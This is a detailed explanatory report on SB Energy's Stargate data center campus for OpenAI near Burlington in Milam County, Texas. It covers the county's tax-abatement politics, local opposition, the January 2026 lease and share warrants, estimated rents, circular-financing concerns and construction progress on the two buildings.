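# SB Energy's Stargate data center campus for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas

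## The companies, the county and the site up to the end of 2025

SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is building the Milam County data center campus in Central Texas for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The campus is near Burlington, about 70 miles northeast of Austin, next to solar farms that SB Energy already operates. OpenAI leased the campus in January 2026, and SB Energy will run it. It is still under construction in December 2026, and SB Energy's website listed it that way in late November. The energy news outlet Latitude Media (2026) reported that SB Energy told investors in September, in the prospectus for a planned share sale, that it had no data center capacity in operation anywhere.

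### OpenAI, SoftBank and Stargate

OpenAI needs computing power to train its AI models and run them for users. In January 2025 it joined the software company Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX at the White House to announce Stargate, a venture to spend up to $500 billion on data centers in the United States. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, became the venture's chairman. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said SoftBank would be responsible for the venture's finances and OpenAI for its operations.

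The name Stargate now covers sites with different developers. In a September announcement, OpenAI (2025) called Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform" and listed some sites that Oracle was developing and others that SoftBank was developing with OpenAI. Milam County is one of the SoftBank sites, which helps explain how SB Energy, a solar company that had never run a data center, came to build one for OpenAI.

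### IT capacity, facility power and nameplate capacity

Data centers and power plants are both measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), but the figures do not always refer to the same quantity. IT capacity is the power available to the computers alone. Facility power is all the power a data center draws, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses, so it is always larger.

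The usual figure for the Milam County campus is 1.2 GW, which Oladimeji (2026) reported in *SB Energy to Build and Operate OpenAI's 1.2GW Stargate Data Center* when the companies announced their January deal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the site through satellite images, company disclosures and regulatory filings, gives a projected IT capacity of 857 MW in *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026). Both figures can be right if the 1.2 GW is facility power, which would include roughly 0.4 MW of cooling and other overhead for each megawatt of computing. SB Energy's website lists a "total capacity" of about 750 MW but does not state whether this is facility power or IT capacity.

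A power plant's nameplate capacity is the most power it can produce at one moment. A solar farm reaches that only in strong sun and produces nothing at night, so 900 MW of solar panels alone cannot keep a 900 MW data center running.

### SB Energy and the Orion solar farms

SB Energy began in 2019 as a renewable power developer. Such developers find land, arrange a grid connection, sign up a buyer for the electricity, raise money and hire contractors to build the plant. Some then sell the plant, but SB Energy describes itself as the long-term owner and operator of its projects. By June 2026 it was running about 2.2 GW of solar farms and batteries in California and Texas, according to prospectus figures reported by Latitude Media. Its headquarters are in Redwood City, California (Bloomberg Government, *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition*, 2026).

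SB Energy came to Milam County for the sun and the land. Its three solar farms there, Orion I, II and III, have a combined nameplate capacity of 900 MW and were energized in 2024. PV Tech's *SB Energy inaugurates 900MW Texas PV cluster with Google data centre PPA* describes their construction. The US manufacturer First Solar supplied more than 1.3 million thin-film panels from its factory in Perrysburg, Ohio. Nextracker provided the motorized mounts that turn the panels to follow the sun, and Blattner handled engineering and construction. Federal law at the time offered a bonus tax credit to projects whose components were at least 40 percent US-made by cost, and SB Energy expected Orion to qualify.

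In November 2022, well before the Orion solar farms were running, Google signed a power purchase agreement for them, a long-term contract to buy a plant's output at agreed prices. The electricity was for Google's data centers in Ellis County, south of Dallas, and for its Dallas cloud region. PV Tech described the deal as Google's largest solar investment in the world. Jennifer Granholm, then the US energy secretary, said at the opening that the project showed how American-made clean energy "can power data centres and our future."

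A data center next to the panels therefore does not automatically run on their power. Google had a claim on that power years before OpenAI had any interest in Burlington, and whether Orion can supply the campus depends on contracts and wiring as much as on distance. Through the solar farms, SB Energy had already gone through construction in the county and dealt with its landowners and commissioners. The company says Orion will bring the county nearly $100 million in revenue over the life of the project, and counts 10,000 jobs during construction. These are promotional figures, which SB Energy does not break down by year or type of work.

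In 2025 SB Energy bought Studio 151, a firm that engineers, builds and operates data centers. Latitude Media dates the company's official turn toward AI infrastructure to that purchase. By the time of the prospectus, SB Energy was calling itself an "integrated data center and power infrastructure company." Much of a solar developer's work carries over to data centers, which also need cheap land, a grid connection, a long contract with a creditworthy customer and a lot of borrowed money. But running computers without interruption is a different skill, and SB Energy had to acquire it. The Milam County campus and Cosmos, in Austin, are the company's first two data center projects. Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026) identifies the Cosmos location as a former site of the manufacturer 3M.

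### The plan of June 2025

SB Energy's plan for Milam County became news in June 2025, before any tenant had agreed to use the site. Drawing on Austin Business Journal reporting, Duke wrote in *SB Energy’s $3B data center bet wants tenants for tax breaks* that the company wanted to build several data center buildings totaling 1.5 million square feet on 595 acres next to Orion, outside the town of Rosebud. Public records showed an expected capital investment of about $3 billion. JF Holdings LLC, of Giddings, Texas, owned the land, and SB Energy expected to buy it. Duke does not give the project's size in megawatts.

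SB Energy planned to build first and then lease the finished buildings to an outside operator, which was unusual. Duke cited figures from the property firm CBRE showing that developers had 463 MW of data centers under construction in the corridor between Austin and San Antonio and had already leased 97 percent of that capacity, leaving only about 14 MW without a tenant. SB Energy was proposing a campus far larger than 14 MW, expecting to find a tenant. Its selling points were the solar farms next door and the large transmission lines in the area, at a time when companies building for AI were looking for sites close to both.

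At a public meeting, SB Energy representative Karl Brutsaert tried to address common objections to data centers. He said the buildings would use a closed-loop cooling system and give off little light and noise.

Milam County responded by approving a reinvestment zone, an area in which a county may grant tax breaks. The zone does not lower anyone's taxes by itself. The Lakelander (2026), reporting on a different data center in nearby Hill County, explained that a county has to create the zone before it can consider a tax abatement, which is an agreement to forgo part of a company's property tax for a number of years.

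The county's commissioners had used the procedure before. The Cameron Herald's *County commissioners OK reinvestment zones* describes an earlier round in which they considered zones for several projects around the old Alcoa aluminum site. They voted unanimously to hold a hearing on Dory Creek, a $414 million data mining center, and three to two to hold one on a $120 million solar farm near Thorndale.

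The county created the zone for SB Energy's data center, but officials said they would not consider an abatement until the company had signed a tenant.

### Why the county waited for a tenant

Duke did not report the county's reasons for the condition, but one may be that a data center's taxable value includes its equipment as well as its land and buildings. The equipment can be worth at least as much as the rest. When Freestone County approved a zone for a data center on 507 acres, the Freestone County Times reported that the real estate improvements could be worth well over $2 billion, and that the tenant's servers and chips might double that figure.

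In June 2025, Milam County had an investment estimate of $3 billion from a company that hoped to lease out the data center. The county could not know whose machines would fill the buildings, how many there would be or what they would cost. Epoch AI now projects a capital cost of $32.5 billion for the finished campus, more than ten times the investment in the county's records from that summer. The projection presumably includes the chips, and part of the gap may come from growth in the plans. Even so, a percentage tax discount agreed in June 2025 could have applied to a tax base that no one present was able to estimate.

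Waiting also let the commissioners find out what an actual tenant would bring in jobs and revenue before they conceded anything. In the meantime, SB Energy had to market the site without a promised discount. The county wanted the project, but by waiting it risked losing a tenant to a more generous county.

Milam County wanted the project because Alcoa had closed its aluminum plant in the area about two decades earlier, eliminating 2,000 jobs. Duke described the region as still recovering. Bill Whitmire, the county judge (in Texas, the elected head of the county's governing body), called the data center valuable for the county's tax income. The emphasis on tax was realistic, because the campus would operate around the clock with few long-term employees. A data center can replace some of the revenue a county loses when a large industrial plant closes, but not the payroll.

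### What is known about the taxes

It is unclear whether Milam County later granted the campus a tax abatement. The county's condition was no longer an obstacle once OpenAI signed the lease in January 2026, but there is no known record of an agreement. Local officials continued to describe the project as a source of money. In Rosebud News' *Open AI Hosts Data Center Open House*, from October 2025, James Denman, the commissioner for the county's second precinct, said the campus would bring taxes to the north side of the county, which "hasn't had nothing like this ever." He gave no figure, and the article did not mention an abatement.

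Such silence is common with data centers in Texas and does not rule out a deal. In an August guide to tracking these projects, the Texas Tribune (2026) warned that technology companies can sign nondisclosure agreements with local officials and use shell companies to keep their names out of public filings. How much residents can find out depends partly on whether a project seeks tax breaks or needs local permits.

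The best available guide to what Milam County might grant SB Energy is the abatement it gave Riot Rockdale, which runs a very large cryptocurrency mine in the county. The commissioners gave Riot 75 percent off its taxes on a new data center for ten years. According to KXXV's *Paving the way for progress*, Riot will pay the remaining 25 percent from 2028 as a "payment in lieu of taxes," a fixed contribution that replaces the ordinary bill. Commissioner Wesley Payne, who cast the only vote against the abatement, told the station that he did not object to every abatement but was "against that high of an abatement on a data center."

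James Pesl, a resident, made the related complaint that the county had handed out a "slew of abatements" when solar developers arrived and was now doing the same with data centers. He did not oppose the data center itself, and other residents told KXXV that Riot had been a good neighbor. The county is not bound to offer SB Energy the same terms as Riot, but the vote shows that a majority of the commissioners could accept a steep discount when a known company asked for one.

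Officials in Bosque County, also in Central Texas, expect a data center there to add $70 million to county revenue over three decades, an increase of 120 percent, The Texas Tribune reported. That averages a little over $2 million a year, which would be trivial for a big city but is a large sum for a rural county. This helps explain why the Tribune found small and rural governments among the keenest supporters of data centers in the state, particularly as Texas law limits their ability to raise money in other ways. Neither Whitmire nor Denman offered a comparable projection for the Burlington campus in the reports that quote them.

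### Water, jobs and the open house

OpenAI introduced itself to the county on October 23, 2025, with an open house at the Milam County Junior Livestock Association. More than 100 residents came, and OpenAI paid for the barbecue. Its staff took questions one at a time around the hall, while SB Energy and three contractors (DPR Construction, M.C. Dean and Southland) had their own tables.

Kaylen Bushell of OpenAI told Rosebud News that the campus would have two buildings of half a million square feet each, built in phases on about 500 acres. That was smaller than the project SB Energy had described in June, which covered 1.5 million square feet on 595 acres. The companies may have dropped a building, or Bushell may have been describing only the first phases.

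The promise on water was still a closed-loop cooling system, in which pumps send the same water round a sealed circuit to pick up heat from the computers and release it through coolers. Many older designs cool by evaporating water, which they must constantly replace. Closed loops therefore tend to use much less water, although the coolers usually need more electricity. Denman cited the system as a point in the project's favor, since it meant the companies were "not wasting water." Neither he nor SB Energy gave a figure in gallons for the first filling or for yearly use, so residents had no number to hold anyone to.

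The local accounts are hardest to reconcile on jobs. Denman said there would be "plenty of jobs" at good wages, and that the companies were looking to hire students straight out of high school in Cameron and Rosebud. Duke had reported in June that the campus would provide few long-term jobs. Both statements can be true if most of the hiring is for construction, as is normal. The Tribune reported that the developer of another planned data center, near Harlingen in the far south of Texas, expects about 1,000 new jobs, of which about 360 would be data center jobs. No one quoted in the Milam County coverage separated temporary jobs from permanent ones, an important distinction for a place that once lost 2,000 permanent jobs all at once.

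The open house is weak evidence of local opinion. Rosebud News quoted no one with an objection, but its report is short and the host had paid for the event. Turnout was good, but people could have come because they supported the project, were worried about it or wanted a free lunch.

### Opposition, and how little a county can do

The best-documented opponent, Rena Schroeder, 62, lives just outside the county on a ranch in Lott, north of the campus, where she keeps rescue livestock and runs a nonprofit for learning with horses. She told The Texas Tribune (2026) in the spring of 2026 that the Stargate project being built south of her property, and what she then learned about data centers elsewhere in the state, had turned her against the Republican Party, which she had supported since her teens. In late March she asked a party meeting in Falls County to back a ban on data centers, and walked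 out when the others wanted her to ask for regulation instead. She had also run in the Republican primary for an open state senate seat and lost heavily.

"I have to fight for Texas land," she said, and asked what would be left for her daughter. The Tribune did not report any particular harm from the Burlington site, where there was little to observe at that stage except construction. The campus pays its county taxes to Milam County, so Falls County gets no property tax from it, even though some Falls County residents live nearby.

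Schroeder is one activist, and neither she nor the guests at the open house necessarily represent local opinion. Her unease is common, though. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 65 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community.

Opponents would have had few ways to stop the project even with the commissioners on their side, because Texas counties have very limited power over what people build on private land outside cities. In March 2026, Brazoria County's commissioners were about to refuse an abatement for a 620 MW data center. Matt Sebesta, the Republican who heads the county's government, told angry residents that the county had virtually no other tools to block it. He said anyone who wanted more should go to the state legislature.

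The reinvestment zone in Milam County mattered because a tax abatement is one of the few things a Texas county has to bargain with, and a county can ask for commitments in return. Without an agreement, SB Energy's assurances about water, light and noise depend largely on the company keeping its word. State lawmakers disagree about whether to give counties more power. Representative Cody Vasut, a Republican whose district includes part of Brazoria County, has promised a bill for 2027 that would let counties regulate large developments. Senator Paul Bettencourt of Houston wants statewide rules instead, arguing that if 254 counties had 254 answers, "stuff would never get built." Representative Helen Kerwin, from rural Glen Rose, has suggested a state guideline that would limit new data centers to closed-loop cooling. SB Energy volunteered to use closed-loop cooling at Burlington in 2025, but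 it could abandon that promise more easily than it could ignore a rule.

### The announcement of September 2025

OpenAI was publicly identified as the tenant on September 23, 2025, about three and a half months after the plan became news, when OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five new Stargate sites, including Milam County. They made the announcement to journalists at the program's first site, a half-finished 800-acre complex in Abilene, West Texas. Fortune (2025) called the event "a victory lap of sorts." Altman and Clay Magouyrk, Oracle's new co-chief executive, used it to answer critics who had questioned whether Stargate was making any progress.

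OpenAI said that it and its partners had reviewed more than 300 proposals from over 30 states since January. Oracle was to develop three of the chosen sites, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a Midwestern location that the companies later identified as Wisconsin. SoftBank and OpenAI were to develop the other two, in Milam County and in Lordstown, Ohio.

The companies gave one joint figure for Milam County and Lordstown, saying the two sites "can scale to 1.5 gigawatts over the next 18 months," or by about March 2027. They did not divide the total between the sites or say whether it measured IT capacity or facility power, and "can scale to" is an estimate of what is possible, not a commitment to build it. If the 1.2 GW that the companies announced for Milam County in January 2026 is the same kind of power, it would make up four-fifths of the joint total.

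The program-wide figures should also be read with caution. OpenAI put Stargate's planned capacity at nearly 7 GW, including the new sites, Abilene and some projects with the cloud company CoreWeave. But it also attributed more than 5.5 GW to Oracle's three new sites and a possible expansion at Abilene. Adding the 1.5 GW from SoftBank's two sites brings the total above 7 GW, even without the original Abilene buildings or the CoreWeave projects. The figures describe plans at different stages, and the partners seem to have rounded them for a press event.

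The two SoftBank sites were also at different stages. SoftBank had already broken ground at Lordstown and expected it to be operating in 2026. In Milam County, SB Energy was "providing powered infrastructure for a fast-build data center site," meaning land and buildings with the electricity supply arranged. The announcement included no lease, price or power source for the campus.

Epoch AI, using satellite images and other records, dates the first land clearing at Burlington to September 27, four days after the announcement. The project's later state registration, in the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026), lists October 20 as the start date for the first building, under the name Freebird Data Center Phase 1. Epoch AI found that by January 4, 2026, the clearing was mostly finished and small sections of foundation were under way.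 SB Energy did this work before OpenAI announced a lease.

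## The January 2026 lease, investment and share warrants

On January 9, 2026, three and a half months after land clearing began at Burlington, OpenAI announced that it had leased the campus from SB Energy. OpenAI and SoftBank also said they were each investing $500 million in SB Energy, which made OpenAI a part-owner of its landlord. The announcement did not mention that SB Energy was also giving OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy its shares later at a fixed price. SB Energy valued the warrants at $3.6 billion when it issued them that month, about seven times what OpenAI was investing. They became public with the prospectus at the start of September.

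### What the companies announced

OpenAI (2026) and SB Energy (2026) published nearly identical versions of the announcement. OpenAI signed a lease for 1.2 GW, which is probably facility power, and chose SB Energy to build and operate the site. A gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 US homes, according to Energy Connects' *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy* (2026), so the campus could draw as much power as roughly 900,000 homes.

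Neither version included a valuation for SB Energy, so readers in January could not work out how much of the company OpenAI had bought. OpenAI will probably own a single-digit percentage after the planned share sale, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026).

The companies also mentioned $800 million in redeemable preferred equity from the investment firm Ares. Preferred shareholders get dividends before ordinary shareholders, and the company can or must buy redeemable shares back, so the money works much like a loan. OpenAI wrote that SB Energy had "additionally secured" the $800 million, as though it were part of the January deal. SB Energy wrote that Ares had invested it in 2025, in Ares's third financing of SB Energy since 2020. The new money in January was therefore $1 billion, not $1.8 billion.

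The two versions also differ on who was making the promises. OpenAI wrote that it and SB Energy had designed the data center to minimize water use, and that both planned to build new power generation to supply it. SB Energy named only itself as the designer and as the company planning the new generation.

OpenAI, SoftBank and SB Energy formed what they called a "non-exclusive preferred partnership," which would combine OpenAI's data center design with SB Energy's experience in construction and power supply. Because the partnership is non-exclusive, OpenAI can keep leasing from other developers and SB Energy can look for other tenants. The companies did not explain what obligations "preferred" creates, and the announcement did not commit OpenAI to a second site.

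OpenAI and SB Energy may have known each other since mid-2024, about a year before SB Energy's plan for Milam County was first reported, without a tenant. Abhijeet Sathe, SB Energy's co-chief executive, said the two companies had worked closely with Studio 151 "across multiple data center projects" over the previous 18 months. He did not name the projects, and he could have meant that each company hired Studio 151 separately.

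SB Energy also agreed to become what the companies called a "major customer" of OpenAI. It would give its employees ChatGPT and use OpenAI's APIs, which let a company's software call on OpenAI's models. TechRepublic reported, citing the prospectus, that SB Energy would buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services through 2028.

The $50 million minimum is large for a small company. Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*, a profile for investors in new share listings, lists 223 employees. Over three years, the minimum comes to about $75,000 per employee per year, far more than office subscriptions could plausibly cost. SB Energy may expect to hire quickly or to use the APIs heavily, but the size of the minimum still suggests that it was partly a condition of the wider deal and not simply an estimate of what the company needed.

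### The terms of the lease

Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate*, an entry in an online directory of data centers, gives the most detailed description of the lease. OpenAI's side signed a separate 15-year lease for each of the two buildings in January 2026. Each lease has two 10-year extensions, so OpenAI could stay for up to 35 years. The tenant normally decides whether to use such extensions. If that is true here, SB Energy can count on only the first 15 years.

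Baxtel is not a party to the leases, so these details are less reliable than the figures SB Energy files with regulators, but they are consistent with better sources. In the prospectus text that Renaissance Capital reproduces, SB Energy describes OpenAI as a customer through an affiliate. Four Points News reported from the prospectus that SB Energy's Austin lease, with a SoftBank affiliate, also has a 15-year initial term. Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on the financing of the Austin building, described that lease as triple-net, the type Baxtel lists for Milam County.

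The tenant in Milam County is Orion DC I, LLC, an OpenAI affiliate. Companies often set up a separate entity for a single property, and such an entity may own little besides its lease, so a landlord could win a lawsuit over unpaid rent and still collect nothing. OpenAI Global, LLC, one of OpenAI's main companies, therefore guarantees the lease, so SB Energy can pursue it for the money if Orion DC I does not pay.

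Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays the taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. This bears on the tax abatement that Milam County declined to discuss until SB Energy had a tenant. SB Energy owns the land and buildings, but if the lease is an ordinary triple-net lease, a discount on the property tax would lower OpenAI's costs. OpenAI also supplies the servers and chips, which add to the taxable value. It would thus be the main beneficiary of any abatement, even if SB Energy did the negotiating. (OpenAI could supply the chips without owning them, for instance by renting them from another company.)

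SB Energy will run the buildings as well as own them. It told investors that it expects income from both leases and service level agreements, according to Renaissance Capital. Under a service level agreement, an operator promises a certain standard, such as the share of time that power and cooling will be available, and usually owes the customer compensation if it falls short.

OpenAI does not appear to be paying for construction directly. On the first building's registration with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, the answer to whether the tenant is providing the private funds for the project is "No." SB Energy must therefore raise the money itself and recover it through the rent. OpenAI's $500 million investment in SB Energy could still go toward the buildings.

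A tenant normally starts paying when the landlord hands over usable space, and SB Energy had no operating data centers when it updated the prospectus on November 19. If the Milam County leases began in early 2027, their initial terms would end in early 2042.

### An estimate of the rent

Published accounts of the Milam County leases do not give the rent, but there are two ways to estimate it from SB Energy's other figures. One is to scale up the rent for the Austin data center, Cosmos. SB Energy estimated that rent at about $2.5 billion over 15 years for a first phase of about 50 MW of IT capacity, according to Four Points News.

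The other way is to calculate an average rent by dividing SB Energy's data center backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts, by the megawatts and years under contract. Latitude Media reported that this backlog is $430 billion. It covers Cosmos, Milam County and an Ohio campus that OpenAI has leased for 20 years. Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of the November 19 filing, gives the IT capacity of each: 50 MW at Cosmos, 753 MW in Milam County and 8,000 MW in Ohio.

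| | Scaled from the Cosmos lease | Scaled from the data center backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | $2.5 billion | $430 billion |
| IT capacity | 50 MW | 8,803 MW |
| Length of leases | 15 years | 20 years in Ohio, 15 years elsewhere |
| Rent per megawatt per year | $3.3 million | $2.5 million |
| Rent for 753 MW per year | $2.5 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Rent for 753 MW over 15 years | $38 billion | $28 billion |

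These figures are illustrative, not reported rents. Cosmos is a reasonable comparison because SB Energy is supplying the same kind of product at both sites, a finished data center in which the customer installs its own servers. But Cosmos, at 50 MW, probably costs more per megawatt than a campus 15 times its size. Its tenant and landlord also belong to the same group, so they may not have bargained hard over the rent.

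The backlog estimate has a different weakness. More than 90 percent of the capacity is in Ohio, where construction costs and financing could differ a good deal from those in Texas. Some of the backlog might also be payments for services, which would make the rent lower than the table shows.

Both estimates use IT capacity. Applying the Cosmos rate to the advertised 1.2 GW would give $4 billion a year, which is almost certainly too high.

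The estimated Milam County rent alone could be about nine to twelve times SB Energy's total 2025 revenue, which was $213.5 million according to Quartr.

### Why a landlord would give its tenant shares

SB Energy granted the warrants as part of a package for OpenAI to become the anchor tenant in Milam County, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026). An anchor tenant is a large customer whose commitment makes a development possible. Shopping centers have long offered department stores cheap rent for the same reason.

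SB Energy badly needed a customer like OpenAI because lenders are reluctant to finance a campus with no tenant. The 15-year lease gave it a named tenant and a schedule of payments to show them. OpenAI was in a stronger position because it had many other proposed sites to choose from.

A landlord in a weak position would usually offer lower rent or some free months, but that reduces the income lenders use to decide how much to lend. Warrants leave the rent unchanged and cost the landlord no cash. The other shareholders, mainly SoftBank before the share sale, bear the cost because each new share OpenAI receives reduces their percentage of the company.

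OpenAI also had an argument for asking for shares, because signing the lease was likely to make SB Energy far more valuable and warrants would let OpenAI keep part of that gain. By May 2026, SB Energy hoped for a valuation of $50 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by w.media.

### What triggers the warrants

The holder of a warrant makes money when the shares are worth more than the fixed price. If the fixed price were $10 and the shares sold for $100, the holder would gain $90 per warrant. Published reports of the prospectus do not include the price OpenAI would pay for SB Energy's shares.

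OpenAI holds about 4 million warrants, TechRepublic reported, and they vest in stages, meaning that it gains the right to use them bit by bit. About 1.73 million, or 43 percent, should vest when the share sale closes, and OpenAI should exercise them at the same time. The rest depend on SB Energy reaching certain market values, which TechRepublic did not list. (w.media links the first batch to the pricing of the shares and not to the closing of the sale, but these normally happen within days of each other.)

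The total value works out to an average of about $900 per warrant in January and $1,375 in June. The warrants that vest with the share sale are probably worth more than this average, since the others may never vest.

None of the reported triggers depends on the campus. OpenAI could receive its first 1.73 million shares before SB Energy finishes a building and before OpenAI pays any rent. If investors lost interest in SB Energy, OpenAI could miss out on the rest even with the campus running perfectly. The warrants therefore reward OpenAI for signing the lease and for how the share price moves afterward, but do little to reward it for being a good tenant.

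As of the fall, the first trigger was still some way off. The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the company might delay the sale until December or possibly 2027, and SB Energy was still private when it updated the prospectus in November.

### How the warrants affect SB Energy's accounts

SB Energy recorded the warrants as a $3.6 billion liability in January and has to estimate their value again for each set of accounts. It reports any increase in the value as a loss, even though no cash leaves the company, and any decrease as a gain.

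By June 30, the warrants' value had risen by $1.9 billion to $5.5 billion. This increase explains much of the loss reported in SB Energy's prospectus. The company lost $3.21 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $138.7 million, according to the Reuters article *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026), published by BNN Bloomberg. TechRepublic attributed the growth in the loss largely to changes in the estimated value of warrants.

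The value of OpenAI's warrants appears to have fallen over the summer. Quartr's summary gives a loss of $1.203 billion from revaluing warrants over the first nine months of the year, well below the $1.9 billion increase on OpenAI's warrants over the first six. If SB Energy had no other warrants to revalue, OpenAI's were worth about $4.8 billion on September 30. This is an inference, not a figure from SB Energy.

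SB Energy's overall loss fits the same pattern. It was $1.914 billion for the first nine months, smaller than the loss for the first six, although the nine-month figure includes only the part attributable to the company's own shareholders. Excluding the warrants, share-based pay and some other non-cash items, the nine-month loss was $117.3 million.

w.media reported that SB Energy treats the warrants as a discount to OpenAI and, once the leases begin, will also deduct their cost from its lease revenue over the term. If it spreads the January value of $3.6 billion evenly over 15 years, the deduction will be $240 million a year, or between a tenth and an eighth of the rent estimated above.

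SB Energy would still receive the full $100 in cash and could use all of it to repay lenders. The size of OpenAI's discount depends on how well SB Energy's shares perform. If the warrants end up worthless, OpenAI will have paid the full rent.

### Whether the warrants belong to Milam County or Ohio

The Next Web's *SB Energy gave OpenAI $5.5bn in warrants to sign a 20-year lease* links the warrants to OpenAI's lease at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Ohio, while w.media links them to Milam County.

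The dates favor Milam County over Ohio. SB Energy issued the warrants in January, the same month OpenAI signed the Texas leases. The Ohio lease came in August, when Kirkland & Ellis announced its work on the deal in *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). The $5.5 billion valuation is also from June 30, before OpenAI had signed anything in Ohio. w.media was reporting on the prospectus itself, in which SB Energy had legal reasons to describe the grant accurately.

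The Next Web's version may be partly right. The January deal included a partnership on future data centers, and SB Energy may have hoped the warrants would encourage OpenAI to sign for more of them. The Ohio lease also affects what the warrants are worth, because it accounts for nearly all of SB Energy's contracted capacity and could help the company reach the market values that trigger the later batches. But no published account describes a separate set of OpenAI warrants for Ohio.

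### The circular-financing objection

Axios (2026) described SB Energy as "awash in a sea of circular financing." In circular financing, companies invest in customers or suppliers, which then spend money with them. The worry is that the same money can circulate among a few firms and make demand for their products look stronger than it is.

SB Energy is a clear example of such ties. OpenAI is its shareholder, tenant and software supplier. SoftBank controls SB Energy, rents Cosmos from it through an affiliate, and is a large investor in OpenAI. The January deals were also linked. Morrison Foerster (2026), SoftBank's law firm, wrote that OpenAI entered into the lease "in connection with the investment."

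As a result, every data center customer SB Energy has signed so far also owns part of it. OpenAI accounts for more than 99 percent of the IT capacity in the November filing, and SoftBank has the rest. Anyone who buys the shares is therefore making a large bet on OpenAI, which makes it hard to agree with Samuel Kerr of the research firm Mergermarket, who told Reuters that SB Energy lets investors benefit from the growth of AI without having to "pick AI winners and losers."

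The main reply to the objection is that the lease is a binding obligation. A tenant with a 15-year lease owes the rent even if it no longer needs the building, whereas a shareholder who loses confidence in a company can sell. If OpenAI honors the lease, it will also pay SB Energy many times more than it gets back. OpenAI's $500 million investment would cover only about three months of the estimated rent, so it could not be the source of the rent SB Energy receives over the lease. The $50 million that SB Energy must spend on OpenAI's products would cover seven to ten days.

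The warrants are a more serious problem for SB Energy's case because of their size. OpenAI received $3.6 billion in warrants for signing the lease, and might have agreed to a higher rent than it would have paid without them. The rent is therefore weak evidence of what an unconnected tenant would pay for the same buildings.

If OpenAI's revenue does not cover the rent, it will have to raise more money from investors, who could include SoftBank. In that case, SoftBank would be funding payments to its own subsidiary. The lease would not prevent this, because it requires OpenAI to pay but does not restrict where the money comes from.

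The lease also depends on the strength of both SB Energy and OpenAI. SB Energy has to deliver the buildings first, and Latitude Media reported that the company warned investors there was "no assurance" it would complete its projects on time "or at all." SB Energy also told investors that it depends substantially on OpenAI and could be materially harmed if OpenAI's finances got worse. OpenAI Global's guarantee does not remove this risk, because a crisis at OpenAI would probably affect both the guarantor and the tenant.

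In Ohio, the chipmaker Nvidia has given SB Energy some protection by guaranteeing part of that campus's residual value, meaning what the property is worth when the lease ends. The guarantee covers about 4.25 GW of IT capacity and could reach $105 billion, according to TechRepublic. There are no reports of a similar guarantee for Milam County. If OpenAI stopped paying there or left after 15 years, SB Energy would have to find another tenant for buildings that OpenAI had designed for itself.

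If OpenAI couldn't pay the rent, SB Energy might easily find a new tenant, since data center space with a power supply was scarce in Central Texas in 2025. But if OpenAI were in financial trouble, demand for AI computing could well have fallen everywhere, making a new tenant harder to find. SB Energy's shares would probably fall too, so OpenAI's warrants would lose value just when it most needed money for the rent.

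## What is being built and how far it has got

SB Energy is building two data center buildings at Burlington. The first was due for completion on October 15, 2026, but as of early December there is no public evidence that OpenAI is running computers in either one.

### The two buildings

The first building is a single-story data center of 548,950 square feet, or about 12.6 acres, according to its registration with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. It has four data halls, the large rooms that hold the computers, along with a loading dock, offices and "supporting infrastructure," which in a data center mostly means electrical and cooling equipment. The owner is a local company, Milam County Data Center LLC.

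The registration, dated April 15, 2026, lists an estimated cost of $470 million and a construction period of almost exactly a year, starting October 20, 2025. Completion in October 2026 was therefore a forecast, still six months away. Texas keeps the register to check that new buildings are accessible to people with disabilities, so the department has little reason to verify the cost or schedule an owner enters.

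The $470 million registered cost at Burlington probably covers the structure but not most of the electrical and cooling equipment. It is too low to be the price of a working data center. If the first building holds half of the campus's 753 MW of IT capacity, the cost is about $1.25 million per megawatt. By comparison, SB Energy borrowed $999 million, or about $20 million per megawatt, to develop 50 MW of IT capacity at Cosmos, its Austin data center, according to Milbank (2026).

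Other developers seem to fill in the same form differently. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists an estimated cost of $6.3 billion for a 738,382-square-foot data center building in Abilene. That is about $8,500 per square foot, ten times the figure at Burlington, though the Abilene building is also a single story.

The April registration does not cover the second building. OpenAI told residents in October 2025 that the two buildings would be about the same size, and Baxtel reported in April 2026 that vertical construction was under way on both. SB Energy also states in its prospectus, as reproduced by Renaissance Capital, that it has 0.8 GW of IT capacity under construction. That matches the combined capacity of Cosmos and Milam County, so SB Energy counts the whole campus as under construction, including the second building.

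If the buildings are equal, each will have about 375 MW of IT capacity. Each of the first building's four halls would then have about 94 MW, nearly twice the entire first phase of Cosmos, which is a large step for a first-time operator.

The registered design firm is Corgan, an architecture practice with an office in Dallas, but Baxtel credits the design to OpenAI. Both can be right if OpenAI set the layout and technical requirements and Corgan turned them into construction drawings, a common division of work.

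Three contractors were at the October 2025 open house: DPR, a general contractor; M.C. Dean, which specializes in electrical systems; and Southland, which specializes in mechanical systems such as cooling. Their presence suggests that they had been hired to work on the campus or expected to be, but the published accounts do not describe their contracts. SB Energy can also do some of the engineering and construction management itself through Studio 151, which it bought in 2025.

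### What SB Energy supplies and what OpenAI installs

According to Quartr's summary of the November filing, SB Energy delivers "infrastructure through the rack, while customers provide servers and semiconductors." In Milam County, that makes SB Energy responsible for the building, the electrical equipment, the cooling system and the racks (the metal frames that hold the servers), and OpenAI responsible for the servers and chips.

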